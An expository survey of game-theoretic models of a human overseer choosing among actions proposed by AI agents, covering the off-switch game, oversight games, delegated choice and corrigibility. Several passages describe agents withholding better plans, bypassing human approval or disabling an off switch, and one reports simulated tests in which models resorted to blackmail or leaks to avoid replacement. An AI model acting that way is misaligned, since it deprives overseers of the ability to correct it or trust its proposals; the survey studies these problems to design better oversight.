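# Game-theoretic models of a human choosing among actions proposed by several AI agents

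## What are the parts of a game between one human and several AI agents?

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. A person choosing among options proposed by several AI systems faces such a decision when the systems have aims of their own. Her choice depends on the options they offer, and those options depend on how they expect her to choose. Researchers in AI safety, the economics of delegation and communication, voting theory and the theory of forecasting have modeled this situation or similar ones. No single model is standard, and these fields use the same words in different senses, so the terms need to be defined first.

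### Players, proposals and the choice rule

Börgers (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Game Theory*, defines a game by a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player ranks higher. For an AI system, the function summarizes what the system would choose and implies nothing about whether it has feelings.

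The human who decides which action to carry out is the principal. The AI systems that propose actions are the agents, and each has its own utility function. Any player may have private information, which the other players do not know. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a game between one AI system and one human in which the AI alone observes one parameter of the situation and the human alone observes another, on which the reward depends.

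A proposal is an action that an agent submits to the principal for approval or selection. An agent withholds when it knows of an action but doesn't propose it, or knows a fact but doesn't disclose it. Models differ in how much freedom they give an agent over what to propose or withhold. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a fixed, already trained policy generates the proposed action, and the AI's only strategic choice is whether to carry it out or ask the human first. Models with several agents usually let each agent choose what to propose from the actions it knows about.

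The choice rule turns the agents' proposals and reports into the principal's decision. Two examples are "take the best offer" and "do nothing unless every agent agrees".

In a made-up example of such a game, a factory manager wants to cut her energy bill and asks two AI agents, A and B, for plans. If she adopts no plan, all three players get a payoff of 0.

| Plan | Known to | Value to the manager | Value to A | Value to B |
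|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation | A | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Control software | A | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| New tariff | B | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that the manager can tell what each plan is worth once she reads it, and that she takes the best one on offer. A then gains by withholding the insulation plan and proposing the software, which is worth 6 to the manager, while B's tariff is worth 5. A gets 4 instead of 1. The manager gets 6, although nobody lied to her and she chose the best plan she saw. If she had known everything the agents know and chosen for herself, she would have got 10, which economists call the first-best value.

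### Four features that separate the models

Models' predictions about what agents will propose differ mostly because of four assumptions: what an agent's utility depends on, whether the principal can verify a proposal's value, who can commit and in what order, and whether any player can pay another.

In the energy example, A's utility depends on which plan the manager adopts, regardless of who proposed it. In other models, an agent gains from being chosen. If A got 1 whenever the manager took one of its own plans and 0 otherwise, it would have no reason to hide the insulation plan. If A were also unsure what B had found, it would have a reason to propose the insulation plan, because a plan worth 10 is harder to beat than a plan worth 6. A developer who trained agents on how often users accept their suggestions might give them a utility like this.

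Its good effect depends on verification, though. The manager could read a plan and see its value. If she had only the agents' word, A could claim the software was worth 12, and an agent that gains from being chosen would have a reason to do so. Other models fall between these extremes. In some, an agent can hide a document but cannot forge one. In others, the principal learns a plan's value only by carrying it out, so she never finds out what the rejected plans would have done.

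Commitment is a player's binding announcement of its strategy before the others move. The principal may commit to a choice rule, but the agents' side can also commit. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) has the AI designers move first. Each designer fixes a conversation rule, which determines how its model will continue any exchange, and the user then chooses her best reply to these rules. The paper compares this commitment to fixing a model's weights and deploying it. In other models nobody can commit, so a promise or threat is credible only if the player would want to carry it out when the time comes.

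The principal can also use payments to influence what agents propose. If money and utility are measured in the same units, the manager can promise A slightly more than 3 for any plan worth 10. Insulation then earns A a little over 4, so A proposes it, and the manager keeps a little under 7 instead of 6. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) treats this power as separate from ordinary commitment, with a leader that can commit to outcome-dependent payments as well as to a strategy. Whether payments matter to an AI agent is a harder question, discussed later with the case for modelling such agents as players at all.

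### What counts as an equilibrium

To predict how a game will go, theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player wants to depart from. The basic version is the Nash equilibrium, which Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) define in the usual way in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', meaning that no other strategy would earn that player more against what the others are doing. In the energy game, it is a Nash equilibrium for A to propose the software, B to propose the tariff, and the manager to take the better one.

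A game can have several equilibria, some much worse for the principal than others. The price of anarchy measures how far the worst equilibrium falls short of the first-best, either as a ratio or as a difference. In the energy game, every equilibrium in which the manager takes the best offer gives her 6, so the shortfall is 4, or 40 per cent of the first-best payoff of 10.

Bayes–Nash equilibrium extends the idea to players with private information. The players share a prior, meaning the same initial probabilities for everything that any of them might know, and each maximises its expected utility given its own information. Suppose A believes there is a probability *p* that B has found a plan worth 8 to the manager, which would replace the tariff and give A nothing. B offers whichever it has. If A proposes the software, it earns 4 unless B has the better plan, so its expected utility is 4(1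 − *p*). If A proposes the insulation, it earns 1 for certain. A therefore withholds the insulation as long as 4(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, or *p* is below three quarters. The possibility of a strong rival proposal can change what A offers, though in this case it has to be quite likely.

When players move in turn and can learn from each other's moves, theorists mostly use perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It requires every move to be optimal given the mover's beliefs, and those beliefs to follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Suppose A sometimes has an independent audit of its plan and always shows the manager an audit that favours it. If A shows her nothing, she should infer that it has no favourable audit and mark the plan down. Bayes' rule gives no answer after a move that the players' strategies exclude. The definition leaves beliefs open at those points, so such games often have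 many equilibria. If nobody holds private information, the same reasoning reduces to backward induction, which works out the last move first, then the move before it, and so on to the start.

In a Stackelberg game, some players (the leaders) commit first, and the others (the followers) see the commitment and respond optimally. The term does not specify who leads. A principal who announces a binding choice rule is a leader. The designers in the model of Collina and colleagues are also leaders, and because they commit simultaneously, they must also be in Nash equilibrium with one another.

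### Committing first and moving last

A game in which each player has two actions shows how much the order matters. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses the payoffs in the table, with the row player's number first. The game is abstract, and the following story is one way to apply it to a principal and an agent. The agent drafts either a narrow plan or a broad one, and the principal either edits the draft or approves it unchanged. A narrow plan achieves nothing until the principal adds to it. A broad plan works as it stands, but she would do better by cutting the part that benefits the agent.

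| | Agent drafts a narrow plan | Agent drafts a broad plan |
|---|---|---|
| Principal edits | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Principal approves unchanged | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the principal moves last, she edits either plan, because editing gives her 1 instead of 0 on a narrow plan and 3 instead of 2 on a broad one. The agent can foresee this, so it drafts the narrow plan, which gives each of them 1, rather than the broad plan, which would give the agent 0. The outcome is the same if they move simultaneously, because editing is better for her whichever plan the agent drafts.

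Suppose instead that she commits first to approving drafts unchanged. The agent then does better with the broad plan, and she gets 2. Giving up the option to edit, which she would always have wanted to use, doubles her payoff. She can do better still by committing to edit with some probability. If she commits to editing 49 per cent of the time, the broad plan gives the agent 0.51 on average, against 0.49 for the narrow one, and her expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of editing approaches one half, her payoff approaches 2.5.

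Commitment helps the principal only if the agent can see it, she cannot go back on it, and the two sides' interests overlap somewhere. Conitzer notes that a mere statement would fail, because she would always gain one more unit by editing after all, and the other player knows it. A human overseer who can change her mind at the approval screen still moves last, whatever policy she has announced. In a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the best strategy to commit to is also the Nash equilibrium strategy, so being able to commit gives no advantage.

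*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that in any finite two-player game, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy has equilibrium payoffs that, taken as a set, are at least as high as those of simultaneous play. The theorem covers only one follower, so it does not settle what happens with several agents. Commitment can still help there, as the energy manager's case shows. If she binds herself to reject any plan worth less than 8, A must choose between proposing the insulation and having nothing adopted, so it proposes the insulation. This is a gamble unless she already knows that a plan worth 8 exists.

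### Why give an AI agent a utility function?

These models treat AI agents as players who pursue their own goals. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue for this most directly in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates a task to a party who knows more and wants something different. Rauba and colleagues argue that systems built from several language models meet both conditions.

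On knowledge, they point out that each agent works from its own limited context of documents and tool results, that nobody can easily read its aims from its parameters, and that its stated reasoning may not match what produced the answer. A principal could in theory inspect everything, but if that took longer than doing the task herself, she would have no reason to delegate. On aims, they rely mainly on experiments, including simulated tests reported by Anthropic in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goals. Such tests show that conflicts of aims can arise, but not how often they arise in ordinary use, where nobody has built the conflict into the scenario.

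When both conditions hold, the economists' distinctions also apply to AI agents. Hidden information is what an agent knows about itself or its task that the principal does not, and hidden action is what the agent does unobserved after she has delegated. Rauba and colleagues describe scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, as what a rational agent does when oversight is imperfect and candour is not rewarded. They also borrow the economists' remedy of changing the rules of the game. In their notation, the principal's choice rule consists of a decision rule that selects the outcome and a transfer rule that assigns rewards and penalties. Agent *i*'s payoff is its utility from the outcome plus its transfer.

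In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) accepts the principal-agent framework as a description of the problems but doubts that the rewards will work, because the self-interest employers rely on is "arguably absent" in AI agents. A bonus motivates a person who wants money. Developers could train a system to want resources of its own, but that would create the conflict of interest that the bonus was meant to solve. Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents come from incompetence, which incentives cannot fix.

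Game theory can model an agent that is incompetent. Sourbut and colleagues define an agent that achieves only part of what it could. If its worst available reply is worth 0 and its best is worth 10, an agent with an error parameter of 0.2 secures at least 8. This agent still has a definite utility function, which it pursues imperfectly. A deeper objection is that a trained model need not have a stable utility function, one that ranks the same outcomes the same way however the question is put. Rauba and colleagues argue that rationality is a more natural assumption for language-model agents than for people, because developers explicitly train these agents to optimise an objective. That argument seems too quick, because training a model to score well on an objective does not guarantee that it will rank outcomes by that objective, or by any fixed one, in situations that the training did not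 cover. The experiments of Collina and colleagues give some reason for caution. They obtained up to a hundred different simulated AI utility functions by having a language model reword a single prompt while keeping its core intent. If rewording a prompt is enough to change the utility function, the function depends on the prompt as well as the model.

One way around this difficulty is to treat the companies as the players. Collina and colleagues mostly write as if the designers were the strategic actors, and a company's commercial aims are probably more stable than a model's. If the models themselves are the players, the difficulty doesn't affect guarantees that hold whatever the agents do. It does affect guarantees that depend on competition, where one agent reveals what another hides because it gains by doing so, since these require agents that reliably respond to incentives.

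### Paying a team, and serving several principals

Two related kinds of model use the same terms for different problems. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025), a principal sets the size of a team and pays each agent a fixed sum plus a share of one noisy measure of joint output. The agents choose how much effort to exert but propose nothing, so the principal has no options to choose among. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) has the same structure. Each agent either exerts effort or does not, and the joint project either succeeds or fails.

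Sourbut and colleagues study several principals, each with one agent that acts entirely on their behalf, such as two self-driving cars choosing routes for their passengers. They prove that the principals' loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum even if every agent shares its own principal's preferences and plays perfectly, because the agents get in each other's way. When a single principal makes the decision herself, this kind of failure between principals cannot arise, and the problems come from which actions the agents propose and what information they reveal.

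### The model families

The table sorts the main families of models by the four features. Each row describes a common version, and individual papers change some entries. The off-switch game, in the first row, models whether an agent will let a human stop it before it acts. Market alignment means that some non-negative weighted sum of the agents' utility functions approximates the principal's. Collusion, in which agents coordinate their proposals in a way that benefits them jointly but harms the principal, has no row because it can occur in any family with more than one agent.

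| Model family | What an agent's utility depends on | Can the principal verify value? | Who commits, and when | Payments | Equilibrium concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval (off-switch game) | The action carried out | Yes, in the basic version | Nobody; the agent moves, then the human responds | No | Backward induction, or perfect Bayesian equilibrium with private information |
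| Delegated choice | The action carried out, often only if the agent proposed it | Yes, once she sees the proposal | The principal, to a rule for accepting proposals | No | Nash or Bayes–Nash |
| Competing disclosure | The action carried out | She can verify disclosed facts but cannot see hidden ones | Nobody, or the agents to a disclosure policy | No | Perfect Bayesian, or Nash among agents who commit |
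| Market alignment | The action carried out | No; she learns through conversation | The AI designers, before the user responds | No | Nash among the leaders of a Stackelberg game |
| Misjudged proposals | The action carried out, or being chosen | Only with error | Usually nobody; the agents know how she errs | No | Nash among the agents, given her error-prone choice |
| Majority and veto rules | The action carried out | No; each agent holds part of the evidence | The principal, to a voting rule | No | Bayes–Nash |
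| Rewarded challenges | Winning the challenge or its reward | In part, by judging or testing disputed claims | The principal, to a procedure and its rewards | Yes | Nash, or backward induction where agents move in turn |
| Rewarded forecasts | The score paid for accuracy, sometimes also the action | Only afterwards, and only for the action carried out | The principal, to a scoring rule and a choice rule | Yes | Bayes–Nash or perfect Bayesian |

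## When will an agent wait for approval instead of acting?

A choice rule has no effect on an agent that acts without submitting a proposal. In the models below, the agent decides whether to submit one. The models begin with one agent and one principal, and most assume that the agent aims to serve the principal.

### The value of waiting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering a single action. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to her. She knows *U* but cannot write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over *U*. The robot's utility is also *U*, so it is trying to do what is best for her without being sure what that is.

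Backward induction solves the game. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, which gives an expected value of E[max(*U*, 0)]. If the robot decides alone, it can only go by the average, so it gets max(E[*U*], 0). The value of waiting is the difference:

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The robot's expected gain from waiting is never negative, because max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

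Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2, and waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is therefore better by 4, which is the expected harm that the human would prevent. If the robot were 99 per cent sure that the action was good, waiting would yield 9.9 and acting 9.8. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and reaches zero only when the robot is certain.

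The result depends on the human's reply carrying information about *U*. If lightning switched the robot off 40 per cent of the time, regardless of the action's value, exposing itself to the lightning would yield an expected 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The robot would do better to act, which has an expected value of 2.

### How human error weakens the result

Waiting and acting lead to different results only when the human stops the action, in which case the robot gets 0 instead of *U*. So waiting is better if the actions she would stop are, on average, harmful, and worse if they are beneficial. A perfectly rational human stops only harmful actions, but one who makes mistakes also stops some beneficial ones.

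Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work this out for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. They represent a fallible human as a rational player with a random utility function. With some probability she maximises her true utility, and otherwise she maximises its negative. The robot cannot see which. Its best move then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that she decides correctly in each of these two cases. Acting beats waiting when

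P(good) × P(she stops a good action) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she stops a bad action) × average loss.

(The printed theorem and its corollary contain misprints. This condition follows from the theorem's proof.)

In the example with stakes of 10, the left side is 6 times her chance of stopping a good action, and the right side is 4 times her chance of stopping a bad one. If she is as likely to stop a good action as to approve a bad one, waiting is better until her error rate reaches 40 per cent. Approving bad actions weakens the robot's reason to wait, but only refusing good ones gives it a reason to bypass her. A very cautious human who stops every bad action and 70 per cent of the good ones gives it such a reason, because the left side is then 4.2 and the right side is 4. A human who approves everything leaves the robot indifferent between waiting and acting, and her approval protects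 nobody.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed a particular kind of error, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. In their model the human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how error-prone she is. With stakes of 10 and β = 10 she errs about 27 per cent of the time, and waiting still yields about 3.3. At β of about 25 the benefit is gone. For a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the value of waiting is

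σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*),

where π(*U*) is the probability that she allows the action, π′ is the slope of that function, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her decisions respond strongly to *U*. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. A robot that is certain of *U* has nothing to learn, so waiting is optimal for it only if she never errs. That may be the right behaviour in some cases. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

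Designers can strengthen an agent's incentive to wait by making it less sure of itself, but this can also make the agent less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of their model where the robot gets a noisy reading of the human's preferences. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating its uncertainty reduced that value more when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human in their model is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If a robot had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

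All these results assume that the agent values what the principal values. Suppose instead that the agent in the original example has its own aims, so that the action earns it 3 whatever the action is worth to her, and being switched off earns it 0. If she makes no mistakes, waiting earns the agent 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and acting earns it 3. Making the agent less certain about her preferences no longer gives it a reason to wait, because it gains even from the actions she would stop. It would wait only if bypassing her carried an expected penalty of more than 1.2.

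### When the principal lacks information

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the human is rational and shares the agent's utility function. It shows that the agent's best choice may then be to act without waiting for her approval.

In the main example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system. The assistant obtains code for the job, and only it knows whether the code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

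| Operating system | Run legacy code | Run modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user on version 1.0 expects an average of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from approving, so she refuses. A user on version 2.0 expects an average of (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The pair's overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code. The user still blocks code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, which is the right reply in both cases when the code is modern. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, higher than for any other pair of strategies. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational user when it has legacy code because she would have blocked that code on version 1.0, the only version where it works.

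Part of the gain from waiting can come from the information it gives the human. If she knows the assistant's strategy, she can infer from a request for approval that the code is modern. The pair would do better still if the assistant could first tell her the type of code, because she would then approve only compatible code and they would get (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. The same is true if the human already knows everything the agent knows. But if the agent knows everything she knows, it can act without her at no loss, so a large enough advantage in knowledge removes the incentive to wait even for an agent that serves her perfectly.

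Between these extremes, making the human better informed can make the agent wait less. In a variant of the example, the operating system can be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always waits under the best strategy, and the pair gets a payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the best strategy has the assistant run one type of code without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3. Adding one message to those the agent can send may also make it wait less. In one construction, this turns an agent that always waits into one that hardly ever does.

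The better-informed pair still gets a higher payoff, so an agent that bypasses its overseer more often is not necessarily serving her worse. A designer who judges safety by how often an agent defers may therefore mistake an improvement for a failure. But an overseer who does not already know that the agent shares her aims cannot tell from the bypassing alone whether it acted for her benefit or its own.

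### When asking and overseeing have a cost

In the off-switch game and its partially observable version, approval takes no effort and the game ends after one decision. *The Oversight Game* adds a series of situations and a penalty for using the human's attention. At each step, the AI either plays (carries out the proposed action) or asks, and the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. Her choice matters only if the AI asks, in which case trusting lets the action proceed and overseeing lets her replace it or shut the system down.

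The paper's guarantees apply to Markov potential games. In a Markov game, the players' actions affect both their immediate rewards and the situation they face next. The game is a potential game if there is a single function Φ of all the players' strategies such that, whenever one player alone changes its strategy, its expected total reward changes by the same amount as Φ. Each player's expected total reward can then be written as Φ plus a term that its own strategy does not affect.

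By the first theorem, if an AI switches from asking to playing in one situation and is no worse off, then under the ask-burden assumption the human is no worse off either. This assumption is that the human's private term does not fall when the AI stops asking. The AI's own private term does not change with the switch, so Φ cannot have fallen. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in her private term, which the AI's strategy can affect. Since neither falls, her value cannot fall.

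The proof is short because the assumptions are strong. At least one of them must be false for the earlier example of an agent that earns 3 from its action whatever the human gets, because bypassing her raises its payoff by 1.2 and lowers hers by 4. The paper presents the assumptions as specifications for designers to meet, most simply by giving both players the same reward. This is reasonable if the designer controls what the ask-or-play component optimises, which is more plausible for a small component trained for this purpose than for the system underneath it.

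The guarantee weakens quickly as the players' rewards diverge. If each player's reward consists of a shared part and a private part of at most κ per step, the AI's switch can lower the human's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which players discount each later step. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe move in the paper's first experiment.

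In the second theorem, both players share a reward that subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action, request and act of oversight. Among the pairs of strategies that never lead to an unsafe action, some pair has the lowest total penalty for requests and oversight. With that pair, neither player can lower this total by changing only its own strategy, unless the change risks an unsafe action. A third result is that if each correction reduces task performance by at most ε compared with following the original policy, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ).

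The safe pair may not be the only Nash equilibrium, however. Suppose the AI always plays and the human always trusts. If the human never oversees, asking only lowers the AI's payoff, and if the AI never asks, overseeing only lowers the human's. This pair is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, however many unsafe actions result. Players who learn independently in a Markov potential game do converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but we can't infer from this alone which one they will reach.

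In the experiments, the agent and the simulated human reached safe outcomes. In the first experiment, a policy was trained to take the shortest route to a goal on a grid, and the experimenters then placed lava across the route in three places. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way, so she corrected the agent with random safe moves. Both players started by intervening about half the time, which gave them many chances to learn that asking and overseeing work together. Within 2,500 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the players' intervention rates eventually settled at 28.2 per cent.

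The second experiment used 144 simulated tasks, such as granting guests access to a smart lock on unclear instructions. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned to act as the AI, and another learned to act as the human. On 30 tasks not used in training, averaged over ten runs, the AI asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky steps and the simulated human oversaw 99.8 per cent of them. At the safe steps, the rates were 3.9 per cent for the AI and 2.7 per cent for the human.

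These numbers show that two models trained on a shared reward can learn when to coordinate. No people took part, so the results don't show that people would respond in the same way. The experiment also didn't test whether oversight catches bad actions, because the experimenters built the tasks so that asking and overseeing together always led to a safe result.

### When a request works as a warning

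Both players in *The Oversight Game* know the state of the world and the rewards. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, from July 2026, keeps that game's costs but gives each player private information. It uses a contextual bandit, a repeated decision problem in which earlier actions don't affect the situation in each new round. This simplification makes exact answers possible for a single round.

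The paper's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the load will probably topple. The operator cannot see this. For an operator who cares about safety, the retrieval is worth 430 on average if the rack is sound and −840 if it is hazardous. She initially believes there is a 30 per cent chance that it is hazardous. The robot assigns a 50 per cent probability to her being this kind of operator. The other kind would never prefer a shutdown. The robot and the operator share the same payoff. Asking reduces this payoff by 100, while overseeing does not reduce it.

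If the operator draws no conclusion from being asked, she calculates an expected payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, which is positive, so she would approve. The robot can predict this. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot carries out a retrieval that it knows to be dangerous.

If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she can infer the hazard from the request, and she stops the retrieval. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the probability that she is the safety-minded kind exceeds 100/840, or about 0.12. Averaged over sound and hazardous racks, the gain compared with never asking is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. Her initial estimate of the danger no longer affects whether the robot should ask. If she ignored the signal, that estimate would be decisive, because she would intervene only if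 it were above 430/1270, or about 0.34, and it is slightly lower, at 30 per cent.

The good protocol is a Nash equilibrium because the players share a payoff and it gives the best joint result. The bad protocol, in which the robot never asks and the operator would approve if it did, is also a Nash equilibrium. The failure therefore comes from the lack of a convention between players whose aims agree. Requiring approval for everything may also have a drawback. If the robot had to ask about sound racks as well as hazardous ones, the operator would learn nothing from a request. This operator would approve them all because of her +49, and each approval would reduce the payoff by 100.

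If the same hazard persists over repeated rounds, the operator can learn about it in two ways. The first is through an accident. In the example, each hazardous retrieval has a 90 per cent chance of toppling the stack or dropping the item, and either would reveal the problem. The second is through a request for approval, which she will grant the first time but treat as a warning from the next round on. This delay raises the robot's threshold for asking from 0.12 to 0.12/γ, where γ is the discount factor, or to about 0.13 when γ is 0.9. The paper compares this strategy only with never asking and leaves the best combination of the two as an open problem.

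### Several agents and separate approvals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that, at the extreme, the robot in their model could represent all AI systems together. This treats the systems as one player submitting a single plan, whereas separate agents make their own requests, and the value of one agent's action may depend on what another does.

Potential games can have any number of players, and *The Oversight Game* ends by conjecturing that it would be desirable for AI agents to be in such a game with humans, so that the paper's guarantees still hold with more players. It leaves the formal extension to future work, but part of it looks straightforward. The proof of the first theorem changes one player's strategy and holds the others fixed, so it should also work with many agents if the ask-burden assumption holds for each of them. The proof would not cover two agents that stop asking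 at the same time.

Things can go wrong even if both agents wait for approval. In a made-up example, Agent A asks a factory manager for permission to take the backup generator out of service tonight for maintenance. Agent B asks for permission to disconnect the plant from the grid tonight for an upgrade. Each job is worth +5 if only that job happens. If both happen, the plant has no power and the total is −20.

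| | B's job refused | B's job approved |
|---|---|---|
| A's job refused | 0 | +5 |
| A's job approved | +5 | −20 |

Suppose the requests reach her separately and she judges each one on its own. Each is worth +5 alone, so she approves both and gets −20. Both agents acted as they should in the off-switch game, and she made no mistake about either job taken alone. The off-switch game assumes that an action has a value *U* that she knows. Here, B's job is worth +5 if she rejects A's and −25 if she approves A's, since approving B's as well takes the total from 5 to −20.

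If she sees the two requests together, or decides on them one after the other and remembers her first answer, she approves one and gets 5, which is the first-best value. Sequential approval can still cause a smaller loss. If B's job were worth 9 alone and A's request came first, she would already have committed herself to A's job, worth 5, before seeing B's request. If she must decide on one request without knowing what happens to the other, and the other goes ahead with probability *p*, approving yields 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p* and refusing yields 5*p*, so she should approve only if *p* is below one sixth.

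The potential-game argument fails here in the same way. Suppose both agents share the manager's payoff and neither job is under way. The payoff rises by 5 if either agent goes ahead alone, but falls by 20 if both go ahead at once. If they move in turn and B can see that A has gone ahead, B holds back.

Agents with their own aims may have no reason to point out the clash. If each agent earns 1 when its own job goes ahead, both earn 1 when the manager approves the jobs separately without knowing that they clash. If she knows, she will approve only one job, and if she chooses at random, each agent's expected payoff falls to one half.

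*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the partially observable off-switch game to many rounds and lets the agent create sub-agents. In each round the agent can shut down, act or wait for approval. Roughly, an agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown, and the paper's definition requires every sub-agent to meet the same conditions in all later rounds. This prevents an obedient agent from escaping oversight by creating a disobedient one. But even if each agent meets the conditions separately, the factory manager may still not know that two jobs, each acceptable alone, are dangerous together.

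The human could review pending requests as a group to find dangerous combinations, but the work grows quickly with the number of requests. Ten requests form 45 pairs, and there are 1,024 ways to approve some, all or none of them. Checking only the pairs would miss dangers that arise only when three jobs coincide, such as the main supply and two backup systems being out of service on the same night.

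## What do agents propose when the human takes the best offer?

The models in this section assume that agents have their own aims but cannot act without the principal's approval. The principal sees what each proposal is worth to her and takes the best one, without paying any agent. Economists call this delegated choice. In the main version with several agents, an agent gains only if the principal selects its own proposal. (A later section covers agents that care about the outcome, whoever proposed it.) Each agent wants to win with a plan it likes, so its proposal depends on the proposals it expects to compete against.

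### One agent and an acceptance threshold

A principal with a single agent has no other offer to compare with the agent's. If she accepts anything, the agent proposes its own favourite plan, so she can protect herself only by announcing in advance which plans she will refuse. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study a principal who fixes the set of permitted projects. She can verify the project the agent picks but does not know which others were available.

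Armstrong and Vickers look for the best permitted set under particular assumptions about payoffs. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, ask how much the principal can lose by delegating the search instead of doing it herself. In their model, the agent draws *n* plans at random from a known distribution. Each plan is worth *x* ≥ 0 to the principal and *y* ≥ 0 to the agent. The agent sees all *n* plans, and the principal sees only the one it proposes. The first-best is the expected value of the highest *x*.

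They first show that she can ignore more complicated procedures. If she asks the agent for a ranking or a list, the agent can work out which plan each possible answer leads to, so it is in effect choosing from the set of plans that the procedure can end in. She would get the same result by announcing that set and letting the agent propose one plan from it.

The simplest permitted set contains every plan worth at least some threshold θ to her. A suitable θ guarantees her at least half the first-best, whatever the agent wants. To choose it, she needs to know *n* and the distribution of *x*, but nothing about *y*. If values vary continuously, she can set θ to the median of the best plan's value, which gives an even chance that at least one of the *n* plans is worth θ or more.

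The proof counts two parts of her payoff. Something clears the threshold half the time, and she then gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2. The other part is the excess over θ. For any given plan, the chance that none of the others clears is at least one half. When the given plan is the only one that clears, the agent must propose it, so she collects at least half of its expected excess. If *x*\* is the value of the best plan, the two parts give

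expected payoff ≥ ½θ + ½E[max(*x*\* − θ, 0)] ≥ ½E[*x*\*].

For example, suppose the agent draws two plans whose values to the principal are uniform between 0 and 1, and always prefers the one that is worse for her. The better plan is worth 0.67 on average, which is the first-best. With no threshold she gets the worse plan, worth 0.33 on average. The median rule sets θ at 0.71 and gives her 0.42, or 63 per cent of the first-best. If she knew that the agent's interests were exactly opposed to hers, she could lower θ to 0.41 and get 0.55. The median rule gives her less because it protects her against every possible agent.

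Kleinberg and Kleinberg found this result by connecting delegation to prophet inequalities, which concern a gambler who sees *n* random prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each on the spot. A prophet, who knows all the prizes in advance, takes the largest. Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold expects at least half of what the prophet gets. Delegation becomes the same problem if the plans are lined up in the agent's order of preference, with its favourite first. The agent proposes the first plan that clears the threshold, and the gambler would stop at the same plan. The gambler's guarantee holds for every order of prizes, so it applies whatever the agent prefers.

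The guarantee improves if *x* and *y* are independent and vary continuously. The principal can then secure about 63 per cent of the first-best by setting a threshold that at least one plan clears with probability 1 − 1/e. If she can also see *y*, she can set a higher threshold for the plans that the agent likes best, as a gambler should take an early prize only if it is very good. For large *n*, this secures about 74.5 per cent.

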